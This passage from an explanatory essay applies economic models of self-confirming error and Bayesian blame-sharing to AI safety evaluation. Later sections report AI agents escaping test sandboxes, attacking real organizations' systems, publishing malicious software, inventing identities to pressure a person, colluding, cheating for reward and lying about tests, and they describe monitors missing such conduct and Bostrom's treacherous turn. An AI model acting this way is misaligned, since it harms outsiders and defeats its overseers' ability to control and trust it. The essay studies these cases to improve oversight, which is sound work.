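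The team could discover this by deliberately varying inspection. If it added one unit, it would expect a result of 2.236 but get 2.618 on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 54 results at the new level would give the team an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Adding only 0.1 units would shrink the difference to 0.038, and the team would need about 5,400 results. By comparing the two levels, the team could work out that e = 1 and therefore that b = 1, provided it was willing to reconsider b. The experiment wouldn't require taking more risk, because the team can increase inspection instead of reducing it.

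The team in the table had already seen such a comparison. When it cut inspection by 0.333 after the first round, its average result also fell by 0.333, which implies e = 1. The team missed this because it used each round's results only to re-estimate e, with b fixed at 2.

Because of the mistake, the team loses 0.073 out of a possible 1.5, or about 5%. If it had been unable to change its inspection level, it would have kept the ideal level and believed e = 0.667, which is closer to the truth than 0.618. Heidhues and colleagues call this learning self-defeating, because people's beliefs become less accurate when they act on what they learn. In another version of their model, where people try to match their action to an unknown state of the world, the eventual loss can be far larger, reaching any multiple of the original overconfidence. People also end up further from the truth when wrong actions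 hurt their results more, since they need a gloomier belief to explain those results.

The same process can lead to too much inspection. A team that wrongly believes b = 0 would move its inspection level from 1 to 2, then to 1.5, 1.667 and 1.6, and settle at 1.618. In this example, excessive caution is the more expensive error, costing 0.191.

Both teams differ somewhat from NASA's. The first cuts inspection because disappointing results have made it trust inspection less, whereas NASA's managers kept flying because safe returns had made them trust the joint more. Both end up with too little protection, but only NASA's managers became less alarmed.

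### Which errors last?

People may never reach an equilibrium, or may soon leave it. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if a person who chooses repeatedly among a finite number of actions eventually settles on one, that action must be a "uniform" Berk-Nash equilibrium. Roughly, if several hypotheses tie for the best fit, the action must be optimal under each. Otherwise, chance runs of data will sooner or later convince the person of a hypothesis under which another action looks better.

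In one of their examples, half of all customers will pay 5, but the seller thinks the fraction is either three eighths or five eighths. These fit equally well, as 0.25 and 0.75 did for the fair coin. If the higher fraction is right, 5 is the best price. But a run of poor sales eventually convinces the seller that the lower one is right, which makes 4 look better. Sales at 4 then favor the higher fraction, so the seller goes back to 5, and the price never settles.

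They also found when a resting point is stable. If an action is the single best choice under every mixture of the best-fitting hypotheses, someone whose beliefs start close enough to those hypotheses will very probably settle on that action for good. Actions that fail this test lack this kind of stability. A wrong belief that supports an action that passes can therefore survive a fair amount of surprising data.

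The theorem has conditions that matter for disasters. The person must think that every outcome that can really happen is possible, so the theorem doesn't cover people who see an accident they had thought impossible. The environment must also stay the same. Initial beliefs still matter. Pegging is stable in this sense for the central bank, but a bank that starts out too afraid of an attack will never try pegging.

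Wrong models can survive competition. Fudenberg and Lanzani imagine a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better results gain followers. A few people then adopt a wider class of models. If the wider class explains the existing data no better, the old behavior can persist, so every self-confirming equilibrium withstands every challenge of this kind.

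For example, a newcomer to the inspection team might consider b = 1 as well as b = 2. The existing results fit b = 1 with e = 1 exactly as well as b = 2 with e = 0.618, so they are no reason to inspect more. But to survive in this sense, the old behavior only has to return in at least one possible course of events. A newcomer who happened to favor b = 1 would inspect more and get better results, and others might follow.

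A wider model can also fit better and still lead to worse decisions. In another example, workers pay a tax rate of one sixth on income up to 5.33 and eleven twelfths on anything above it. They can choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and 4 is best. Workers who think the tax is a flat percentage choose 5. Newcomers realize that the rate may rise with income, but all their data come from people working at 5, close to the point where the rate jumps. They infer that the rate climbs steeply everywhere and choose 3, which leaves them worse off than the workers with the cruder model, so the cruder model survives.

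Some wrong models do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo show that workers whose tax rate rises smoothly with income can choose exactly the right effort while believing the rate is the same at every income. If they fit a straight line to their tax bills, allowing for a fixed charge as well as a rate, the slope gives the right rate around their own income, which is the only rate they need to choose their effort.

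Errors are easier to find when people act in different ways. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group whose members have similar preferences is more likely to keep a wrong model, because its members act in similar ways and produce little data about other actions.

### Choosing what to test, patch and deploy

These economists write about sellers, workers and central banks, so applying their results to AI developers is only an illustration. But developers do choose much of the evidence they later learn from. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 of its AI system's sessions in a month and finds misbehavior in 100 of them. Its managers decide the problem is minor, so they review only 1,000 sessions the next month and find misbehavior in 10. The number of known incidents has fallen by 90%, although the share of reviewed sessions with misbehavior is still 1%.

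The managers can avoid that mistake by dividing by the number of sessions reviewed. An error about sessions nobody reviews is harder to correct. If reviewers look only at coding tasks because they expect no trouble elsewhere, their findings cannot show whether that expectation is right.

Patching can mislead even a developer that sees all the data. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Each student's next performance is independent of the last, so a student who has just done badly will probably do better next time whatever the instructor says. If the instructor criticizes everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the criticized students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised ones decline by the same amount. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and ends up criticizing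 even some above-average performances.

A developer that patches its system after every unusually bad week will usually see a better week afterward, even if the patches do nothing. Many patches do work. The developer could find out whether a patch works by giving it to a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves.

Decisions about deployment can preserve excessive caution as well as excessive confidence. If a company never lets its system handle medical questions because it expects dangerous answers, it won't learn from use whether it was right. The central bank could try a peg and abandon it, but a company may be unwilling to risk harming patients to find out. It can instead test the system on old cases, if it has reason to think the system would answer similarly in real use.

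The stability theorems are a poor guide to how long such errors last, because they describe the long run of one decision repeated under fixed conditions, and AI developers keep replacing their systems. A new system may expose an old error by behaving differently, or it may lead the developer into a new error before they have enough data to correct the old one.

### Do people question their models?

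A remaining objection is that a careful person would doubt the model class. Esponda and Pouzo write in their survey that it is sometimes natural to assume people have no such doubt, for example when they don't recognize their own bias.

The objection is strong against some of the examples, where the mistake lasts only while nobody checks. The seller expects 6.7 sales at the high price and gets 2, so anyone who kept separate records for the two prices would soon notice the gap. The instructor could notice that students' first performances don't predict their second ones. With a model that allowed for this, the instructor would correctly learn that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

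But the inspection team could check its predictions every month and find nothing wrong. It would have to doubt its model without any sign of failure, then change its inspection level to test the model.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested how readily people question such an assumption. They gave 171 people in Bonn, mostly students, an intelligence test and asked how well they thought they had done compared with others. The participants then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a score that depended on the hidden number, the accuracy of the guess and their own rank on the test. They also had tables showing which combinations of hidden number and rank could explain the score, so they could conclude that they had overrated themselves.

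The share of participants with an accurate view of their rank rose from 7.6% to 25%, and the errors about the hidden number were smaller than the theory predicts. But almost 80% of those who began overconfident were still overconfident at the end. As a group, overconfident participants made worse guesses as they received more feedback. This effect was significantly weaker in a control condition where the feedback didn't depend on their guesses.

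In a further experiment, the score depended on a stranger's rank instead of the participant's own. Overconfident participants were then more willing to lower their opinion of that rank, and their guesses were less far off. This gives some support to having people who didn't build a system question the assumptions about its safety, although making four guesses in a laboratory is very different from working on a product for years.

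People who are willing to revise a model may still not find the right one. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite research in which people who met evidence they couldn't explain made small adjustments but didn't usually consider the correct model.

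## When is mild AI misbehavior reassuring?

AI developers often catch their systems misbehaving in small ways. For example, a coding agent might claim that it ran a test it had skipped. A developer that has seen many incidents like this and nothing worse may conclude that its future systems won't be very dangerous either. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how present misbehavior relates to future danger.

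People who hold a severity model judge the danger of future AI systems by how serious present misbehavior is. They expect that if AI is going to be dangerous, even early, weak systems will misbehave seriously, though they may lack the skill to do much damage. Mild misbehavior is therefore reassuring to them. On a threshold model, serious danger appears only once a capability or an opportunity passes some level. Below that level, a system that will become dangerous behaves much like one that never will, so people should expect mild misbehavior in either case.

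The crane operators could likewise treat past lifts as a sample of future ones or assume that the cable had a fixed breaking load. But they knew that the danger depended on the load, whereas an AI developer may not know which ability or opportunity the danger depends on, or how close its systems are to having it.

### The case for reassurance

The argument for taking comfort from mild incidents has three premises.

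1. Dangerous tendencies show early, while systems are too weak to do much harm.
2. These tendencies grow gradually as systems become more capable.
3. Tests and monitoring catch them as they grow.

If all three are true, developers will see serious trouble coming and have time to deal with it. There are good reasons to believe each one. A system that has only just become able to deceive people will probably do it badly, so its developer should catch some failed attempts before any succeed. Frequent new versions can keep each increase in capability small. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, describes the optimists' point that engineers usually test designs in limited, safe environments before releasing them. OpenAI also studies its systems in real use and refines their safeguards as capabilities advance, a principle it calls iterative deployment in *Reasoning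 models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026).

Repeated testing can lead to measurable progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods for getting around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Testers can measure the danger of people misusing a system by trying to misuse it themselves, but they have no equally direct way to measure what it would do of its own accord in a new situation.

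### The treacherous turn

The best-known objection comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with a scenario in which AI systems gradually start to operate trains, cars, robots and military vehicles. Accidents occasionally happen, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AI. As the systems become smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

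Meanwhile, researchers are testing a much more general AI in a sandbox, isolated from the outside world. It behaves well, and better as they make it more intelligent. Anyone still worried is up against a clear trend, a history of false alarms, and large industries and scientific careers that depend on AI. The researchers let the system out, and a catastrophe follows.

The people in this story read their data correctly, since smarter systems do have fewer accidents when poor judgment is the cause. But as Bostrom writes, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A system with good judgment and the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it improves, so the earlier trend is a poor guide to its safety.

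Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a case in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, but begins to pursue its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why the same goals could produce both kinds of behavior. A weak agent may get more of what it wants by trading with others, and it has to seem friendly because its operators can shut it down. A strong agent can take what it wants and resist shutdown.

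An AI could behave this way even if it doesn't care about its own survival. Bostrom suggests that it might expect its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure believe they have learned something and trust the next system more.

A treacherous turn can also begin without any deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money, and it pleases the sponsor more as it becomes more capable. Eventually it realizes that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Earlier tests for dishonesty would find nothing, because the system had nothing to hide until it thought of this plan.

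One objection to the deceptive version is that concealment is a skill. If systems acquire it gradually, some should try to hide their goals and fail, and those failures would look serious. But they help only if developers notice and understand them. Training a system until such failures disappear from tests could either remove the bad goal or teach the system to hide it better.

### How much a mild incident shows

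Suppose a developer tests a system for a month and finds nothing worse than a mild incident that its monitors caught. If the danger is low, this result has a probability of 0.6. If the danger is high and the severity model is right, the probability is only 0.1, because the developer would probably have found something worse. If the danger is high and the threshold model is right, the probability is 0.5, because a system below the threshold behaves almost like a safe one.

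The incident therefore favors low danger over high danger of the severity kind by 0.6/0.1, or 6 to 1, but over high danger of the threshold kind by only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2 to 1. The table shows three observers who initially put the chance of high danger at 50%. The observer in the middle column splits that 50% equally between the two kinds.

| Months with only a mild incident | Chance of high danger, severity model only | Chance of high danger, both models | Chance of high danger, threshold model only |
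|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 27% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | About 1 in 60 million | 7.5% | 14% |

All three are right to become less alarmed. But after five months the first observer is practically certain of safety, while the second still sees a one in six chance of high danger, nearly all of it from the threshold kind. The second observer's belief in a threshold danger rises from 25% to 28% after the first month, because the mild incident counts heavily against the severity kind.

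These figures depend on each month bringing independent evidence. If the same monitor examines the same system on the same tasks, ten months may provide little more evidence than one. The figures also apply only to a system that stays below the threshold. A developer that releases a more capable version each month is moving closer to that threshold, as the crane operators did when they raised the load.

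The result is sensitive to the 0.5. If a dangerous system below the threshold behaved exactly like a safe one, the probability would be 0.6, and a mild incident would not be evidence either way. If some systems malfunctioned on purpose to reassure their developers, as Bostrom imagines, the probability might be 0.7, and a mild incident would be slight evidence of high danger.

However, someone who believes in a threshold can't explain away every result like this. People who follow Bayes' rule expect no change in belief on average, so if a serious incident would make them more worried, seeing anything else must, on average, make them less worried. The dispute is about how much less, and about how probable a threshold danger was to begin with. People can't settle that second question from a record of mild incidents, so they have to rely mostly on evidence about how AI systems fail and how well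 people can watch them.

### Do AI systems fail at random?

A treacherous turn requires a system that pursues one goal consistently over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look like that. Their project, part of a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has a consistent error, or bias. A model whose answers scatter has variance. They split the total error into the two parts:

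error = bias² + variance,

and defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

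Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. That would support the severity model in one respect, because if failures are random, repeated tests will turn up a fair sample of them, and no system is holding back its worst behavior for later.

But the harm from random failures could still jump when people give an AI more control, even if its tendency to fail hasn't changed. In their summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The same lapse would be trivial in a system that only answered questions.

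Critics also doubt that the experiments support the inference. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. The measure also ignores the size of the total error. A system that almost never fails could count as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random, but this would offer no protection against the goals it pursues successfully. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning leads to more scattered answers because a long chain of plausible steps can justify more of the available answers than a short one. The scatter may therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

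The researchers accepted some of this. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of them, replied that they had revised their summary to make clear that incoherence is separate from the overall amount of error. They also acknowledge in the paper that the method needs tasks with known right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals. A system that concealed a goal by answering every test question correctly would produce no errors to classify. The study is therefore modest evidence that the failures of the models of summer 2025 looked more like incoherence than the pursuit of hidden goals, and weak evidence about how systems with much greater capabilities will fail.

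### Systems that are harder to watch

The case for reassurance also requires that people catch dangerous behavior. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out while they work.

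In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its own and other leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, and called this limitation reassuring. A model that can't control its written reasoning will have difficulty hiding a plan there. But by November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can increase this control. They also found that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their basic ability to predict text improves. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

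AISI's tests suggest the same. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews and other research to assess how people's ability to oversee AI might change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported what the institute had since found in testing models before their release, and concluded that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

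凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers were worried about the model's reduced visible reasoning.

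AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, did so in 32%.

These results show what the models can do when instructed, not what they are inclined to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its test runs, even though AISI had a pre-release version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and models struggled to keep specified content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign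 that the trend will reverse by itself.

The findings weaken the argument that mild incidents are reassuring, though they are not direct evidence for a treacherous turn because they don't show that any system has a dangerous goal. If monitors miss more of what systems do, a dangerous system is more likely to leave a record in which the only incidents caught are mild. The 0.1 and the 0.5 in the example should both move closer to 0.6, so the same record should reassure people less. The jump from 6 minutes to 40 also suggests that an ability relevant to oversight can improve a great deal between one set of tests and the next.

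### What experience can teach

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give reasons to expect that experience will remain useful. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They plan to regularly give AI systems long, open-ended tasks, partly for early warning that AI can automate AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

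Their view bears on whether mild misbehavior is reassuring, though they do not discuss that question. If organizations hand over control slowly, systems will make many of their mistakes in minor roles before anyone trusts them with major ones. Systems would then reach a threshold of opportunity gradually, even if their capabilities jumped. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), argues that safety concerns already slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work. One of its examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in testing but badly in hospitals, where real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed.

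This argument is strongest where organizations are cautious. But AISI notes that people already use AI to speed up AI development, and that agents may work in critical infrastructure and financial services. The early incidents have not all been mild, either. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledges that agents in one of its own tests took sustained action against real people, which should alarm anyone who holds the severity model.

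Kapoor and colleagues also want society to rely on many defenses and to focus more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This makes sense under either hazard model, because a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer whether or not anyone predicted the failure.

Experience also lets developers correct specific faults. Suppose a developer finds that in 10% of tasks its coding agent lies about having run tests. The developer trains it not to, and then finds it lying in only 1%. If the fault really is rarer, users are better off, and on the severity model the developer should also worry less about future systems. But the agent may instead have learned to lie only when it doesn't detect a check. To tell the difference, the developer has to find out what the agent does when it sees no sign of being checked.

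*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it added warnings with training in mind or asked OpenAI to exclude its outputs from training, which one would not expect a treacherous system to do. But a system with a bad goal could use the same kind of reasoning to protect that goal from correction.

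### Telling the models apart in time

Another month of mild incidents gives developers little evidence about whether the danger is low or will become serious past some threshold. If they wait for a serious incident to find out, they may already have crossed that threshold. They need something they can observe while the stakes are still low, and that would look different in the two cases.

Developers could keep the system the same and change its apparent opportunities. For example, in an isolated test, they could leave a password where the system can find it, without suggesting that it use it. If the severity model is right, a system that has misbehaved only mildly should continue to misbehave only mildly. If it behaves much worse as soon as it seems able to get away with it, the developers have found a threshold while crossing it does no harm.

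They could also vary the strength of the monitor. A treacherous turn depends on how strong the system is relative to the people and programs watching it, so a less capable system can reach the threshold when the monitor is weak. If a system behaves well under a strong monitor and badly under one it can fool, that is a warning ordinary testing would miss.

A clean result is harder to interpret, because the system may suspect a test. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. That doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result. But suppose a dangerous system would take the password half the time if it suspected nothing, and never if it suspected a test. If it never suspected a test, developers would have a 97% chance of catching it in five independent runs. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would take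 the password in only 2% of them, and developers would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

Tests of opportunity would also miss Bostrom's electrode case, where the system has not yet thought of the dangerous plan. To look for that kind of threshold, developers can give the same task to increasingly capable systems and see when a new strategy appears. A simple task may reveal such a change earlier than a complicated one, because a system needs less ability to find an unintended solution to it. But a change on a simple task shows only that thresholds can occur, and developers would still have to estimate where the dangerous one lies.

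## How do side explanations protect a belief in safety?

A developer that finds serious misbehavior in a test has to decide whether the AI system is dangerous or something was wrong with the test. To predict that a safe system will do no harm, the developer must also assume that the test environment worked, the instructions were clear and the logs are accurate. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, either the belief that the system is safe or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone can't establish which.

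The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951. Quine argued that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change their other beliefs drastically enough. This is the Duhem-Quine problem. Logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up, but people can use Bayes' rule to divide the blame, given how confident they were in each belief beforehand.

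### Dividing the blame

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its system is safe and, independently, 60% sure that it set up a test correctly. The test then produces an anomaly, such as a serious harmful action. An anomaly is impossible if both beliefs are true and has a 50% chance otherwise.

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of an anomaly | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system, correct setup | 54% | 0% | 0% |
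| Safe system, faulty setup | 36% | 50% | 78% |
| Unsafe system, correct setup | 6% | 50% | 13% |
| Unsafe system, faulty setup | 4% | 50% | 9% |

The developer's belief in safety falls only from 90% to 78%, while their belief in the setup falls from 60% to 13%. They mostly blame the setup because they trusted it less to begin with.

The philosopher Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, gives a general formula for such cases. If h is the initial belief in the main hypothesis and a is the initial belief in an independent auxiliary, then

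belief in the main hypothesis afterward = h × (1 − a) / (1 − ha).

With h = 0.9 and a = 0.6, this gives 0.78. If the developer had been 95% sure of the setup, the same anomaly would have cut its belief in safety to 31%. Careful checks before a test therefore make it harder to explain away a bad result afterward.

Jon Dorling (1979) had used a similar calculation, in *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem*, to defend nineteenth-century astronomers' decision to keep Newton's theory. John Couch Adams had found that the theory, as astronomers then applied it, explained only about half of the Moon's apparent acceleration. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 90% and gave 60% to the auxiliary hypothesis that tides had no important effect. On his estimates, Adams's finding barely changed the probability of the theory but reduced that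 of the auxiliary hypothesis to 0.3%. The astronomers were right, because tides slow the Earth's rotation and make the Moon seem to speed up.

In *How to Never Be Wrong*, Samuel Gershman (2019) argues that this kind of reasoning can explain why people keep strong beliefs despite contrary evidence, without assuming that they are irrational. But the calculation takes the initial 90% confidence as given, so a developer with no good reason for that confidence would divide the blame in the same way.

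### One error or several?

If anomalies keep coming, it matters whether each one needs its own excuse.

| Anomalies | Belief in safety if each needs a fresh setup error | Belief in safety if one lasting error covers them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 59% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 78% |

When every test has a new setup, a safe system produces an anomaly 20% of the time, because the setup has a 40% chance of being faulty and a fault has a 50% chance of causing an anomaly. An unsafe system produces one 50% of the time, so each anomaly multiplies the odds of safety by 0.4. If a single lasting error could explain every anomaly, only the first one lowers the odds. Later anomalies are equally likely from a safe system and an unsafe one, so the developer can see any number of them without becoming more worried.

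A developer that doesn't know whether errors are lasting or fresh should end up with a belief in safety between its values in those two cases. If it initially considers them equally likely, three anomalies leave its belief in safety at 68%.

NASA's engineers blamed the O-ring damage first on the putty, then on record cold, then on a weak leak test. Each explanation was plausible, but needing a new one each time should have made them less confident in the joint.

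### Does the explanation predict anything new?

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such rescues. He called a rescue progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of its predictions come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates what people already know. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. He later blamed an oddity in Mercury's orbit on another unseen planet, Vulcan, which seemed just as sensible until astronomers searched for it. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the oddity without it.

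One such prediction is that anomalies caused by a lasting setup error should stop once someone repairs it. Suppose the developer in the example repairs the setup and is certain that it is correct. A clean test would then raise its belief in safety from 78% to 88%. Another anomaly would refute that belief, since there would be no auxiliary left to blame.

Sometimes the side explanation is correct. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They later found a loose fiber-optic cable, and their corrected measurements agreed with relativity. If the developer likewise inspects its test and finds a fault that made the anomaly equally likely from a safe or an unsafe system, its belief in safety should return to 90%.

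### The escapes of 2026

That condition became important in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. The models had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

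On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also exceeded their limits in tests by two outside organizations, the security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counted at least four such disclosures in a month.

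The organizations gave different reasons. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' own conduct. AISI had opened internet access on purpose and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, its instructions also wrongly implied that the agents could not solve the task within its limits.

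OpenAI's models had broken through the isolation themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes their behavior to a habit of cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized messages between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals. All these tests also ran without some of the safeguards used in public products.

### Access and conduct

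A misconfigured environment explains how an agent could reach outside systems, but not why it attacked them. Suppose the developer in the example confirms that it left internet access open by mistake. If a safe system with that access would attack an outsider 10% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time, the attack should lower belief in the system's safety from 90% to 64%, even though the setup error was real.

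Strevens's formula misses this because it assumes that an anomaly only refutes the bundle. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. The formula omits what an agent does after it gets out, which is further evidence about the agent.

AISI acknowledged that its faulty instructions did "not fully explain the behaviours," because agents sometimes acted the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents realized it was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group. OpenAI found that some other agents refused to take part, so the environment did not force an agent to attack.

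Anthropic explained its models' conduct as well as the open connection. It said in July that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts it this way: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." If so, the attacks would be weak evidence of how a model treats people it knows to be real.

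In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation after testing it. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed the evidence it had seen, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% of it that way.

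The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the software, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. It dropped its original plan only when the researchers edited the record to state outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

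Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also concluded that its own claims about the model's beliefs, based on the model's words, should not have been so strong. The model's account was a lasting side explanation. For example, when outside security scanners installed its software, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic also found that a monitor designed to read such reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake.

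Another detail from July became less reassuring. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, and Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but the original outcome was probably lucky.

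### What the setup does explain

Some of the same experiments support the setup explanation. If the internal model attacked outsiders partly because it had no acceptable way to give up, offering it one should change its behavior. Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then ended the task every time within four turns of losing its assigned target. From a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

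OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public products could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. By Lakatos's standard, these are successful predictions, and they give developers good reason to expect that clearer limits and a safe way to stop will prevent many attacks. They don't make the original conduct acceptable, because a system that respects other people's property only when reminded needs constant reminders. Claude Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder of its limits in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

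OpenAI's claim that the circumstances were unusual is less convincing. Its technical report describes the Hugging Face incident as an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. The parts of that combination had occurred before, though the full combination may well have been rare. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so agents regularly faced tasks that seemed impossible. Serious unauthorized communication between agents had increased during training. In late May, staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When a security alert in June led responders to the same kind of activity, they advised that the run did not need to stop.

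OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind, rather than using the unusual circumstances as a reason to carry on as before.

### How many causes?

The incidents are not all independent evidence of failed containment. All four of Anthropic's occurred in tests that the same partner had built. Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers in the environment where OpenAI's model had broken into a real website. One lasting fault may therefore explain how the models in all these cases got internet access.

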